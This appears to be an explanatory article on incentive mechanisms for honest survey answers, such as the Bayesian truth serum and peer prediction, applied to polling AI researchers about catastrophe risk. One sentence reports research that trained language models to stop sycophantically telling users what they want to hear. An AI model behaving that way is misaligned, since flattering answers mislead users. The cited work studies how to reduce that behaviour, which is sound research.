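Projection can be rational. In the Philadelphia example, perfectly logical people predicted 78% or 66% depending on their own answer. Projection is also why a guess can reveal something about the person who makes it. But a surveyor who has only the guesses can't work out how many people hold the view without knowing how strongly people project. Suppose the average guess is 26%, and people who don't hold the view guess 10%. If those who hold it guess 50%, they make up 40% of the staff, but if they guess 90%, they make up 20%.

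A respondent's guess also depends on whom they have heard from. Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of scaling in 2022 did not reflect what most NLP researchers thought, which would explain why those researchers greatly overestimated support for it. Tech Brew (2025) reported another survey team's complaint that the range of researchers' views was "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people". AE Studio found that funding in effective altruism matched what members believed others wanted more closely than it matched what members themselves wanted. After a resignation post as widely read as Coxon's, researchers would probably guess that more of their colleagues feared extinction, even if nobody's opinion had changed.

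The wording of the question matters because colleagues may not say what they believe. A researcher who thinks that half the office is worried, but that most of those worried will deny it, should give a low number when asked what colleagues will say and a higher one when asked what they believe. In Saudi Arabia, Bursztyn and colleagues found that men's guesses about other men's answers closely matched their guesses about those men's true opinions. However, the answers came from an anonymous survey, which gave respondents little reason to lie.

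The difference could be larger for statements to the press, where Coxon claimed senior staff tone down their fears. A surveyor could ask employees of AI companies what share of their senior colleagues put the risk above 10%, and what share would say so to a reporter. If the first figure were much higher, that would support Coxon's account without exposing any individual. The answers would still only be employees' beliefs about their colleagues, which could be wrong. Even Bensinger, who knows the field well, overestimated how worried safety researchers were.

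## How does the Bayesian truth serum reward an honest answer?

The *Bayesian truth serum* is a way of paying people to answer a survey honestly when nobody can check their answers. It gives high scores to answers that turn out to be more common than respondents collectively predicted. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) showed that, under certain assumptions, people expect to score highest by telling the truth, even if they think few others share their view. The surprisingly popular rule uses the same comparison to pick one answer for a group, while the truth serum uses it to score each respondent.

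### Paying for answers that nobody can check

A proper scoring rule can't reward honest forecasts of human extinction, because nobody would be left to check them or collect the payment. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 schemes for cases where nobody can check answers in time, and gives global catastrophes as one example. Experts who can collect a reward only if no catastrophe happens earn most by reporting no risk. Later events also couldn't show whether a researcher had reported their real estimate.

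The simplest alternative is to reward people for agreeing with each other. Lehmann describes an online game in which two players label the same picture and score points if their labels match. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx is more likely to score by writing "lynx", because the other player probably can't identify the species. Players therefore guess what most people would say.

Paying survey respondents for agreeing with each other would give people with unpopular views about AI risk another reason to hide them. Suppose a surveyor asks AI researchers whether they put the chance of a catastrophe from AI at 10% or more, and pays $10 to anyone whose answer matches that of a randomly chosen colleague. A researcher whose honest answer is yes, but who expects only 34% of colleagues to say yes, would expect to earn an average of $3.40 for saying yes and $6.60 for saying no.

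In 2005 Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser published a method that does not favour the majority. The surveyor uses each person's answer to work out what someone with that view should predict about a colleague's answer, then pays the person according to how accurate that prediction is. To do this, the surveyor must already know how strongly one researcher's opinion indicates another's. Prelec's method avoids this requirement by asking respondents to make the predictions themselves.

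### The two questions and the score

Each respondent picks an answer from a fixed list of any length and predicts what percentage of respondents will pick each answer. A researcher asking about the probability of a catastrophe would have to offer ranges, such as "below 1%", "1% to 10%" and "above 10%".

A respondent who picks answer *k* receives this score:

log(*a*ₖ / *g*ₖ) + *w* × Σⱼ *a*ⱼ log(*p*ⱼ / *a*ⱼ)

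Here *a*ₖ is the actual share of respondents who picked answer *k*, and *g*ₖ is the geometric mean of the shares that respondents predicted for it. In the second part, *p*ⱼ is this respondent's own prediction for answer *j*, *a*ⱼ is the actual share for that answer, and Σⱼ means adding up over every answer on the list. The weight *w* is a positive number that the surveyor chooses, and the logarithms are natural. To find the geometric mean of *n* predictions, the surveyor multiplies them and takes the *n*th root, so the geometric mean of 10% and 40% is 20%. Averaging the logarithms of the predictions gives the logarithm of their geometric mean.

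The first part, the *information score*, is positive if the respondent's answer is more common than people predicted and negative if it is less common. If 40% of respondents say yes and the geometric mean of their predictions of that share is 26.2%, everyone who said yes gets log(0.40 / 0.262), or about 0.42 points.

The second part, before weighting, is the *prediction score*. It is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. If 40% say yes, someone who predicted 34% loses 0.008 points and someone who predicted 22% loses 0.08. This is a logarithmic proper scoring rule, so respondents do best on average by predicting the shares they expect.

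The prediction score also discourages people from lowering their predictions to make their own answer look surprising. In a survey of 200 people where 40% say yes, a respondent who says yes and predicts 1% instead of 34% slightly lowers the geometric mean of the predictions, which adds about 0.02 points to their information score. But with a weight of 1, the bad prediction lowers their prediction score by 1.17 points. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used the truth serum to train language models to stop telling users what they want to hear, and found that the benefit disappeared when they left out the prediction score.

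In a very large survey, answering honestly is the best strategy at any positive weight, because a respondent's prediction barely affects their information score and their answer barely affects their prediction score. With a weight of 1, the scores add up to zero whatever people report, so some respondents must score below zero unless everyone scores exactly zero. Few people would join a survey that might charge them money. Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues (2019), in *Incentive Compatible Surveys via Posterior Probabilities*, suggest paying everyone a fixed fee plus an amount that depends on their score.

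### Why people expect others to underestimate their view

Holding a view gives a person a little more evidence that others hold it too. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) explains this with a question about whether people have ever exaggerated their tax deductions. People who have exaggerated think it is more common than people who haven't do, and both groups know this. Those who have exaggerated therefore expect the average estimate of how many people have exaggerated to be lower than their own. Because their own estimate is their best guess, they conclude that the group will underestimate the number. By the same reasoning, people who have never exaggerated conclude that the group will underestimate how many are honest.

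The same thing happens with AI risk. Suppose a researcher counts as worried if they privately put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, and everyone starts out thinking that the share of worried researchers is equally likely to be 40% or 10%. A randomly chosen researcher is four times as likely to be worried if the share is 40% than if it is 10%. Worried researchers therefore raise the probability of the 40% share from 50% to 80%, and expect 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34% of researchers to be worried. Unworried researchers lower that probability from 50% to 40%, and expect 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 10% = 22% to be worried.

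A worried researcher expects 34% of colleagues to predict 34% and the other 66% to predict 22%, so the average prediction should be about 26%. Worried researchers know they are probably in the minority, but they expect that minority to be larger than people predict. An unworried researcher expects 78% of people to say no and the average prediction for "no" to be about 75%, so they also expect their own answer to be surprisingly common.

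### The scores in the worked example

To show that honesty is the better strategy, we need to calculate the score in both cases. Comparing these averages isn't enough, because the score uses logarithms and a "yes" does badly if only 10% of researchers turn out to be worried. If 40% are worried and everyone answers honestly, the logarithm of the geometric mean prediction for "yes" is 0.4 × log(0.34) + 0.6 × log(0.22) = −1.340, so the geometric mean is 26.2%. We calculate the other entries the same way.

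| | If 40% are worried | If 10% are worried |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean prediction for "yes" | 26.2% | 23.0% |
| Information score for saying yes | +0.424 | −0.832 |
| Geometric mean prediction for "no" | 73.0% | 76.7% |
| Information score for saying no | −0.196 | +0.160 |

Respondents don't know which column applies, so they weight the two by how likely they think each is.

| | Expected from saying yes | Expected from saying no |
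|---|---|---|
| Worried researcher | 0.8 × 0.424 − 0.2 × 0.832 = **+0.17** | −0.8 × 0.196 + 0.2 × 0.160 = **−0.12** |
| Unworried researcher | 0.4 × 0.424 − 0.6 × 0.832 = **−0.33** | −0.4 × 0.196 + 0.6 × 0.160 = **+0.02** |

A worried researcher expects to score about 0.30 points higher by saying yes, even though they expect only a third of their colleagues to agree. An unworried researcher expects to score about 0.35 points higher by saying no. An honest "no" scores only 0.02 points on average because nearly everyone expects "no" to be common, so it can't be much more common than predicted. Adding the prediction score does not change which answer is better, because it lowers a researcher's average total by the same amount either way. With a weight of 1, that amount is about 0.04 points for a worried researcher and 0.06 for an unworried one.

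An honest person can still score badly. If only 10% of researchers turn out to be worried, each one who truthfully said yes gets an information score of −0.83, so a surveyor can't use low scores to identify liars. Weaver and Prelec compare the truth serum to a school test. Two students may sincerely give different answers and one of them loses marks, but each does best by writing down the answer they believe.

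A high score indicates that the respondent had a good idea of how opinion was divided. Cvitanić and colleagues describe a second result from Prelec's original work, that when everyone is honest and the weight is 1, respondents rank by the probability they gave to the share that turns out to be true. Suppose 40% of respondents are worried, and a worried researcher gave that share a probability of 80% while an unworried one gave it 40%. The worried researcher's total score is then higher by log(0.80 / 0.40), or 0.69 points.

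This doesn't make the worried researcher a better judge of catastrophe. Cvitanić and colleagues point out that economists who are good at estimating how many of their colleagues will predict high inflation may not be good at predicting inflation. A government that used truth serum scores to decide which AI researchers to listen to could end up choosing those who know the most about their colleagues' opinions.

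### Why lying lowers the expected score

The proof depends on treating each answer as a forecast of how many people hold the view. Suppose that 40% of researchers are worried. An unworried colleague thinks there is a 40% chance that this is the true share. Learning that you were worried would give this colleague more evidence and raise the probability to 73%. A worried colleague would raise it from 80% to 94%.

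These increases match the ratios in the information score. The unworried colleague's probability rises by a factor of 1.82, which is also the actual share of "yes" answers divided by that colleague's prediction, 40% / 22%. For the worried colleague, both ratios are 1.18. They are equal because of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Since the logarithm of a geometric mean is an average of logarithms, the information score for "yes" is the average of log(1.82) and log(1.18), weighted 60% for unworried colleagues and 40% for worried ones, which is 0.42, as before.

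The truth serum therefore rewards respondents according to how much their answer would raise the probability a random colleague assigns to the true share. This is again a logarithmic proper scoring rule, but the respondent forecasts indirectly, through the colleague. An honest answer leads the colleague to the same probability the respondent would reach after learning the colleague's view, because both would then have the same evidence. A false answer leads the colleague to a probability the respondent knows to be wrong.

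If a worried researcher and an unworried colleague pooled their evidence, they would put the probability of the 40% share at 73%. If the worried researcher said no, the colleague would put it at 31%, so the researcher would in effect be reporting 31% to a proper scoring rule while believing 73%. If the colleague were also worried, the researcher who said no would in effect be reporting 73% while believing 94%. Both misreports lower the researcher's expected score.

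The general formula covers any number of answers and any starting beliefs. If someone's true view is *t* and they report *k* instead, the information score they can expect to lose is

Σₛ P(*s* | *t*) × D(*t*,*s* ‖ *k*,*s*)

P(*s* | *t*) is the probability that a random colleague has view *s*, according to someone with view *t*. D is the *relative entropy*, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Here, each set describes what people would believe about the group after learning two people's views. Those views are *t* and *s* for the first set, and *k* and *s* for the second. Relative entropy is zero if the sets are identical and positive otherwise, so a lie can never raise the expected score. In the example, a worried researcher who says no loses 0.66 × 0.37 + 0.34 × 0.15, or about 0.30 points, which matches the difference between +0.17 and −0.12 in the table, allowing for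 rounding.

*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) gives a shorter proof of a related result. When everyone is honest, the average information score measures how much one person's answer reveals about the group to someone who already knows one colleague's view. Lies and random answers can't reveal more than people's true views would, so the average score is at least as high under honesty as in any other *equilibrium*, meaning a situation in which nobody expects to gain by changing only their own report.

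### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes infinitely many respondents, so that no single answer affects the shares, but in a small group each answer does. Suppose three people take the survey and the other two are unworried, say no and predict 22% for "yes". If the third person says yes, "yes" makes up 33% of the answers, more than anyone predicted, and earns an information score of 0.42. Saying no would earn only 0.25, so an unworried person might do better by lying. Mytsyk and colleagues note that answering honestly is also the best strategy in large but finite groups, but how large depends on respondents' starting beliefs, which the surveyor does not know. Later researchers have designed versions for small groups.

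Respondents must also have a *common prior*, which means they start from the same beliefs and differ only in private information. In the example, everyone began with equal odds on 40% and 10%, and everyone knew that the others did too. The surveyor doesn't need to know these odds. But the assumption implies that people with the same view make the same prediction, and Weaver and Prelec acknowledge that these predictions vary considerably in practice. They also doubt that people have a starting belief separate from their own opinion.

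The score can favour the rarer answer when respondents' predictions vary widely. Suppose that 26% of researchers say yes, and that half of all respondents predicted 5% and the other half 47%. The ordinary average of the predictions is also 26%, but the score uses their geometric mean, which is only about 15%. A "yes" therefore earns 0.53 points, while a "no" earns 0.04. Respondents who foresaw this would have a reason to say yes whatever they believed.

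The theorem assumes a common prior and treats each person's view as a random draw from the whole group, so it doesn't account for people who know that their colleagues are unusual. Someone on a safety team whose closest colleagues are nearly all worried has different evidence about the field from someone who is equally worried but works among sceptics. The two would give the same answer but make different predictions about how others will answer.

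A third assumption is that people with different views give different estimates of how common those views are. They usually do, because people tend to project their own views onto others. Weaver and Prelec cite a 1977 experiment in which students who were willing to walk around campus wearing a "Repent" sign gave higher estimates of how many others would be willing than unwilling students did.

But the difference may vanish if everybody already knows how opinion is divided. If researchers had all read a reliable survey showing that 40% of them were worried, both groups would predict 40% and every answer would earn zero, so nobody would gain by telling the truth. A surveyor who wants to use the truth serum every year might therefore have to keep the results secret. The reward also shrinks when people give the same answer for different reasons, according to Mytsyk and colleagues. If one researcher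 says yes because they fear AI-designed weapons and another because they fear losing control of AI, each answer is weaker evidence about the other than if they shared the same worry.

The theorem also assumes that everyone else answers honestly, but the truth serum can still reward honesty when some people lie, if respondents expect the lying. Suppose half of the worried researchers say no, and everyone knows that half of them do. The share saying yes will be 20% or 5%, and people will halve their predictions. A worried researcher can still expect a score of +0.17 from saying yes and −0.05 from saying no. Mytsyk and colleagues proved a general version of this result for groups in which any fraction of respondents, short of everyone, gives the answer that somebody else wants to hear.

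Lying does more damage when people don't expect it. If half of the worried researchers say no but everyone predicts as if all of them will say yes, "yes" answers will be less common than predicted. If only one worried researcher realised this, they would expect a score of −0.52 for saying yes and +0.12 for saying no. AI researchers who hide their fears without their colleagues knowing would therefore lower the scores of worried colleagues who answer honestly.

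The truth serum also cannot rule out everyone lying in the same way. If all worried researchers said no, all unworried ones said yes, and everybody adjusted their predictions to match, they would earn the same as if they had been honest. Kong and Schoenebeck proved that no method can always reward honesty more than such a swap if the surveyor doesn't know respondents' starting beliefs, because a group with few worried members who tell the truth looks the same as a group with many worried members where everyone reverses their answer. Kong and Schoenebeck consider such swaps unnatural and risky, and thousands of researchers seem unlikely to coordinate one.

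For AI researchers, the most doubtful assumption is that respondents care only about maximising their score, as Prelec (2019) states it in *"Truth serum" mechanisms for survey research*. At $100 a point, a worried researcher in the example would expect to gain about $30 by saying yes instead of no. Someone who thinks a "yes" might lose them a promotion will probably say no, and so will someone who cares more about getting a low figure into the newspapers than about $30. Cvitanić and colleagues acknowledge that the respondents in their model have no reason to lie and need only an incentive to tell the truth. They leave people who want to manipulate the result to future work.

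A surveyor could combine the truth serum with anonymity, so that fear no longer outweighs the payment. Paying people according to their answers normally requires knowing who gave which answer, but respondents could collect their money with one-use codes that do not reveal their names.

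## When does the truth serum fail, and what are the alternatives?

Prelec's truth serum can reward lying if the group is small or if its members start from different beliefs, and few respondents could follow the scoring. Lehmann reviews many alternatives that address these problems, but most require something else, such as more questions or a surveyor who already knows how researchers' opinions are related.

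Take the same survey as before, in which worried researchers expect 34% of their colleagues to say yes and unworried ones expect 22%.

### Small groups

Witkowski and Parkes (2014), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, give an example with three respondents in which the original truth serum costs an honest person 0.45 points on average and earns a liar 0.30. Their *robust* version asks the same two questions but works with three or more people. To score Ann, the surveyor uses the answers of two colleagues, Ben and Carla:

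1. The surveyor takes Ben's prediction of the share who will say yes.
2. If Ann said yes, the surveyor raises Ben's prediction. If she said no, the surveyor lowers it by the same amount. The change is the largest that would keep both the raised and the lowered figure between 0% and 100%.
3. The surveyor treats the result as Ann's forecast of whether Carla said yes, and pays Ann for it with a version of Brier's rule.
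4. The surveyor pays Ann by the same rule for her own prediction.

Suppose Ann is worried and Ben is not. Ben predicts 22%, and Ann's answer changes that to 44% if she says yes or 0% if she says no. If Ann knew Ben's view as well as her own, she would put the chance that Carla is worried at 32%. That is closer to 44% than to 0%, so Ann does better by saying yes. If Ben were worried too, the choice would be between 68% and 0%, and Ann's own figure would be 38%, which is closer to 68%. Ann's own view is always extra evidence about Carla's, so Ann's figure is always above Ben's prediction if she is worried and below it if she is not.

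Nobody can lose money under this method, because each of the two payments lies between 0 and 1 point. But a worried researcher earns only about 0.08 points more by being honest than by lying, and an unworried one about 0.03 more. The method also still assumes a common prior and handles only yes-or-no questions, although Lehmann mentions a later version for longer lists of answers.

### Leaving out the predictions

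Some respondents may not want to predict what their colleagues will say. The 2005 method of Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, known as *peer prediction*, asks only for the respondent's own answer, but the surveyor must already know the figures of 34% and 22%. A "yes" then counts as a forecast that a randomly chosen colleague will say yes with probability 34%, and a "no" counts as a forecast of 22%. If the surveyor pays up to $100 by Brier's rule and Ann and Ben are the only two respondents, Ann receives these amounts:

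| | Ben says yes | Ben says no |
|---|---|---|
| Ann says yes | $56.44 | $88.44 |
| Ann says no | $39.16 | $95.16 |

If Ben is honest and Ann is worried, she earns an average of $77.56 for saying yes and $76.12 for saying no. If she is unworried, she earns an average of $82.84 for saying no and $81.40 for saying yes.

Honesty pays only if the surveyor has the right figures. Ann earns most by choosing whichever forecast is closer to what she expects, and the midpoint between the two forecasts is 28%. If she is worried but works among sceptics and expects only 20% of her colleagues to say yes, she earns more by saying no. An unworried researcher at a very pessimistic organisation earns more by saying yes. Carvalho, Dimitrov and Larson (2013) point out in *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes* that the surveyor needs past answers to work out these figures, which is a problem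 for any new survey. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2025) describes payments that still work when the surveyor is somewhat uncertain about the figures. In its worked example, honesty earns 0.54 on average, answering without looking at the question earns nothing, and lying loses 0.74.

A *Bayesian market*, which Aurélien Baillon proposed in 2017, is easier to explain to respondents. In the simple version that Lehmann describes, respondents who say yes buy an asset, and those who say no sell one. The asset is worth $1 times the share of people who say yes, and the surveyor sets the price. If the price is 28 cents, worried researchers want to buy because they expect the asset to be worth 34 cents, and unworried ones want to sell because they expect it to be worth 22 cents. Each side expects to gain 6 cents from the surveyor.

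The price has to lie between the two groups' expectations, so the surveyor must either guess it or set it at random, in which case it will often fall outside that range. Each market also covers only one yes-or-no question. Lehmann considers asking whether the probability of a major AI crisis this century is at least 1%, at least 2% and so on, but concludes that 100 such questions would exhaust respondents. Three or four thresholds would probably be enough for most purposes.

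### When everyone gives the safe answer

Suppose Ann and Ben both fear their employer and answer "no" whatever they believe. Under the peer-prediction payments above, each receives $95.16, compared with an average of $81.52 if both are honest. Neither can gain by switching, since a lone "yes" would earn $88.44. Economists call this an *uninformative equilibrium*, because the answers no longer depend on what anyone thinks and so give the surveyor no information about the risk.

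If Ann and Ben both know which answer is safe, each can guess that the other will give it, even if they never discuss it. Carvalho and colleagues cite evidence that experts with a reputation to protect tend to keep their forecasts near the likely consensus, while those still building one tend to exaggerate whatever they think the consensus will understate. A survey of established researchers could therefore drift towards the safe answer even if nobody colludes.

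It is also an equilibrium for both people to say yes, but that pays each of them only $56.44. In the Bayesian market, agreeing on yes is the more profitable lie. If everyone buys at 28 cents, the asset is worth a dollar and each person gains 72 cents. If everyone sells, each person gains 28 cents. Either gain is far more than the 6 cents that honest people expect.

The robust truth serum has the same weakness. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) note in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* that people who all give the same answer receive the largest possible reward. If everyone in a group says no and predicts that nobody will say yes, each person earns 2 points, while honest researchers would average about 1.6. Prelec's original score is less vulnerable. With a weight of 1, it neither rewards nor penalizes collusion, because a group averages zero whether it colludes or answers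 honestly.

In *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) make honesty the best-paid equilibrium of peer prediction for yes-or-no questions by choosing the scoring rule carefully and slightly modifying the payments. The surveyor still has to know the common prior, which is hard to learn when the group may be hiding its views.

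### Asking many similar questions

A surveyor who asks several questions can recognise people who always give the same answer. Dasgupta and Ghosh propose paying two people when they agree, minus a deduction for agreement that would have happened anyway. For example, Ann and Ben each receive $100 if they give the same answer to one question. The surveyor then compares Ann's answer to a second question with Ben's answer to a third, and deducts $100 from each of them if those answers match. If both always say no, the payment and the deduction cancel out, so they earn nothing.

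Honest people gain on average because their answers match more often on the same question than on different ones. Suppose every question divides researchers as in the running example, with either 40% or 10% worried, independently for each question. Honest answers then match 67% of the time on the same question and 62.5% on different questions, and the average payment is $4.50 per question. If Ann is worried, she does better by saying yes, even though most colleagues say no, because she expects Ben to say yes with a probability of 34%, compared with the usual 25%.

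Dasgupta and Ghosh also proved that honesty becomes essentially the only equilibrium if each question has even a small chance of reaching someone who can be trusted to answer it honestly. The surveyor doesn't need to know who that is. But the method covers only yes-or-no questions and assumes that people's honest answers tend to agree.

Kong (2019) dropped that last assumption in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*. The smallest version of the method uses four yes-or-no questions, which the surveyor splits into two pairs. If Ann and Ben each say yes to one question in a pair and no to the other, they score 1 for that pair when their answers match and −1 when their answers are opposite. Otherwise they score 0. The surveyor multiplies the two scores and pays the result. With more questions or more answer options, the same calculation uses the determinant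 of a table of the two people's answers, a number that is zero when one person's answers give no information about the other's.

Someone who says no to everything always scores 0, and honesty earns at least as much as any other strategy, whatever the other person does. Respondents don't need a common prior. But if everyone else says no to everything, every strategy earns zero, so Ann would have no financial reason to be honest. Reversing every answer also earns the same as honesty, because it changes the sign of both scores and leaves their product unchanged.

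The average reward for honesty can be tiny. With the odds of the running example and a payment of $100 per point, an honest pair has about a 1.3% chance of winning $100 each and a 1.1% chance of losing $100 each, for an average gain of 20 cents each. The guarantee also applies only to average payments. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) looks for schemes in which honesty is the better gamble for anyone who prefers more money to less, and finds that several well-known schemes in this family do not meet this standard.

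Recent proofs largely rule out a shorter questionnaire. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) shows that no useful payment with these guarantees exists for three or fewer shared questions, and that for four or five yes-or-no questions Kong's is the only one. It also presents a scheme that needs fewer than three questions on average, but the number varies at random, so some people would have to answer many more. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (Kong, 2026) proves that the minimum for a fixed number of questions is always twice the number of answer options, so a survey with five probability ranges would need ten questions. If Ann answered on a five-point scale and Ben said only yes or no, Ann's average payment would have to be zero.

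These methods are poorly suited to AI risk because they need questions that look alike in advance and have unrelated answers. A researcher who thinks the danger is overblown will probably say no to questions about extinction, loss of control and engineered pandemics. Answering no every time earns nothing, whether the researcher is sincere or hiding their fears. Kong's 2019 proof also assumes that people use the same strategy on every question, but a nervous employee might answer the harmless questions honestly and lie about extinction. The methods would suit a narrower task, such as having safety staff judge whether each of twenty incident reports describes a serious loss of control.

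People may also agree for reasons that have little to do with their own judgment. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, give the example of asking which US state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, so someone who knows the answer is Maine may say Florida to match them. Employees of an AI company could likewise all give the company's official position on every question. If that position is yes on some questions and no on others, subtracting chance agreement will not detect this. Kong and Schoenebeck suggest also asking experts what less informed people would say, which assumes that experts know this. In a survey on AI risk, each side would probably regard the other as less informed.

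### Disagreement about theory

Peer prediction, Bayesian markets and both versions of the truth serum all assume a common prior. Two people can disagree completely about AI and still satisfy that assumption if the same private information would lead them to expect the same answers from colleagues.

The truth serum assumes that people share a common prior and differ only in what they have observed, which is reasonable for people who have each stayed one night at the same hotel. AI researchers have often seen the same evidence and interpreted it differently. If two of them read the same report on the cyberattack against Hugging Face, one might see an early case of an AI system seeking power and the other a fault that engineers will fix. In *Peer Truth Serum*, Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017) distinguish the common prior from the further assumption that people who observe the same thing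 change their beliefs in the same way. They know of no situation in which this second assumption is reasonable. Their own method replaces it with a weaker condition but keeps the common prior.

Theories about AI can also come with theories about colleagues. Suppose worried researchers think that most of the field has never read the arguments, and expect only 15% to say yes. Unworried researchers think that alarm has become fashionable, and expect 30%. If each side knows what the other predicts and treats its own expectation as exact, the truth serum's information score works out as follows:

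| | Expected from saying yes | Expected from saying no |
|---|---|---|
| Worried researcher | −0.59 | +0.17 |
| Unworried researcher | +0.21 | −0.06 |

Both sides now do better by lying. Projection probably makes a complete reversal unusual, but some researchers could easily think this way. A surveyor who asks for predictions could check afterwards whether people who gave the same answer made similar predictions, but Lehmann found no truth serum study that reported doing so.

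A better formula would not remove the problem entirely. *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (2026) proves that payments that make honesty best under one set of starting beliefs can make lying best under another, unless both sets lead people to the same expectations about each other. Witkowski and Parkes developed a version of their method that doesn't need a common prior, but it requires asking people both before and after they receive their private information. It can work for hotel guests but not for opinion polls, whose respondents already have their opinions. It might also work if a laboratory asked its staff what they expected of an unpublished safety test, showed them the results and asked again.

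*Choice matching*, which Cvitanić, Prelec, Riley and Tereick proposed in 2019, can make use of disagreement about theory. As Lehmann explains it, each respondent answers the uncheckable question and also makes a checkable forecast. The surveyor pays respondents partly for the accuracy of their own forecast and partly for the average accuracy of everyone who gave the same answer to the uncheckable question. Respondents therefore want to join the group whose forecasts they trust most, which should be the group that shares their view.

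Suppose worried researchers put the chance of a serious AI incident within two years at 60%, and unworried ones put it at 20%. If half of a $100 Brier payment depends on the forecasts of people who gave the same answer, a worried researcher who claims to be unworried expects to earn $8 less than by answering truthfully. Neither side would gain if everyone agreed to give the safe answer, because each would then be paid partly on forecasts it considers worse than its own.

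The method fails if the two groups make similar forecasts, or if people's forecasts don't match their views. When Zawojska and Krawczyk tried choice matching in Warsaw, they paired a question about paying for solar panels with one about paying for reforestation. Lehmann reports that only 54% of participants thought people willing to pay more for one would pay more for the other, and 25% thought the opposite. AI risk has a similar difficulty. Someone who, like Hubinger, considers today's models low risk but fears later ones might forecast few incidents in the next two years, and would earn more by joining the unworried group.

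### Choosing a method for a poll

For a single yes-or-no question put to 50 researchers, the robust truth serum and choice matching look most practical, because the surveyor doesn't need to know in advance how opinions are related. Choice matching protects better against everyone giving the safe answer, provided the surveyor can find a near-term event about which the two sides disagree. With 500 respondents, the surveyor can also use the original truth serum and offer several probability ranges.

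| Method | People needed | What each person reports | What the surveyor must know | Fit for a one-off poll of AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original truth serum | Many, but the minimum depends on the common prior | An answer and a prediction of others' answers | Nothing about opinions | Uncertain with 50, better with 500 |
| Robust truth serum | 3 | Yes or no, and a prediction of others' answers | Nothing about opinions | Good size for 50, and with 500 it still prevents losses |
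| Peer prediction | 2 | An answer | What people with each view expect of others | Poor with 50 or 500, unless an earlier survey supplies the figures |
| Bayesian market | Enough that one answer barely moves the asset's value | Yes or no | A price between the two groups' expectations | One threshold with 50, several with 500 if each person sees only one |
| Choice matching | Several people for each answer | An answer and a checkable forecast | An event on which the groups' forecasts differ | Yes or no with 50, several ranges with 500, but payment must wait for the event |
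| Agreement minus chance agreement | 2 | Yes or no to at least two similar questions | That honest answers tend to agree | Poor for one risk question at either size, better for judging many incidents |
| Kong's determinant method | 2 | Answers to at least twice as many similar questions as there are options | That the questions are alike and their answers unrelated | Poor for one risk question at either size, and the rewards may be tiny |

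## Do payments for honesty change what real respondents say?

Experiments on payments for honesty have had mixed results. In most of the early ones, people who could earn money under the Bayesian truth serum admitted to more misconduct or made fewer false claims than people who received a fixed payment. Two later experiments, whose plans reviewers approved before data collection, found no such improvement.

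No published survey on AI risk appears to have used payments for honesty, so the evidence comes from other subjects. AI Impacts paid every respondent a flat $50, and the UCL team paid nothing. A laboratory at MIT, where Prelec works, lists truth-serum projects on art, chess, medical diagnosis and political forecasting but none on AI, though the list ends in 2021.

### Psychologists and questionable research practices

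In the experiment most like a survey of AI researchers, published in 2012, Prelec, Leslie John and George Loewenstein asked psychologists whether they had ever engaged in each of ten questionable research practices. They emailed the anonymous survey to 5,964 psychologists at major American universities, and 2,155 replied (36%), though a third of those did not finish.

To keep the survey anonymous, John and her colleagues gave money to charity rather than to respondents. They told the control group that they would make a donation for each respondent. They told the other group that the size of the donation would depend on how truthful the answers were, according to a scoring method published in *Science*. They linked to the article but did not explain the formula. They then used the scores to set the donations, as they had said they would.

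| Practice, shortened | Admitted, control group | Admitted, truth serum |
|---|---|---|
| Not reporting everything the study measured | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Checking the results before deciding whether to collect more data | 55.9% | 58.0% |
| Reporting only the studies that "worked" | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Checking the effect on the results before deciding whether to exclude data | 38.2% | 43.4% |
| Not reporting all of a study's conditions | 27.7% | 27.4% |
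| Claiming to have predicted an unexpected finding | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Rounding a result so that it looks statistically significant | 22.0% | 23.3% |
| Stopping early after getting the hoped-for result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Claiming without good grounds that traits such as gender made no difference | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

Admission rates were higher under the truth serum for nine of the ten practices, but only the differences for stopping data collection early and for claiming to have predicted an unexpected finding were statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The average admission rate for practices other than falsifying data was 36.6% with the truth serum and 33.0% without it.

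John and her colleagues argue that the incentive had the most effect on the practices people found hardest to defend. That would make sense, since people have the most reason to lie about those. But without the question about falsifying data, the pattern was weaker and no longer statistically significant. The share of people who admitted to falsifying data rose from 0.6% to 1.7% with the incentive, a difference of only about ten people if the two groups were about equal in size.

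The survey also asked respondents to guess what share of psychologists had engaged in each practice, and what share of those would admit it. The second guess gives another way to estimate how common a hidden view is. Suppose 20% of AI researchers say extinction is likely, and they guess on average that half of those who think so would admit it. The implied true share is 40%. Using such guesses, John and her colleagues put the share of psychologists who had falsified data at 9%, about five times the share who admitted it. But the guesses can be wrong, and for a few practices this calculation gave slightly more than 100%.

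Fiedler and Schwarz (2015), in *Questionable Research Practices Revisited*, objected that such figures greatly exaggerate how common the practices are, because they count a psychologist who rounded one result once the same as one who does it in every paper. In a survey of German psychologists, they multiplied the share who had ever engaged in a practice by how often those people repeated it. For example, if half of psychologists have done something, but only in one study out of twenty, it affects 2.5% of studies. Their estimates were orders of magnitude lower than the earlier figures.

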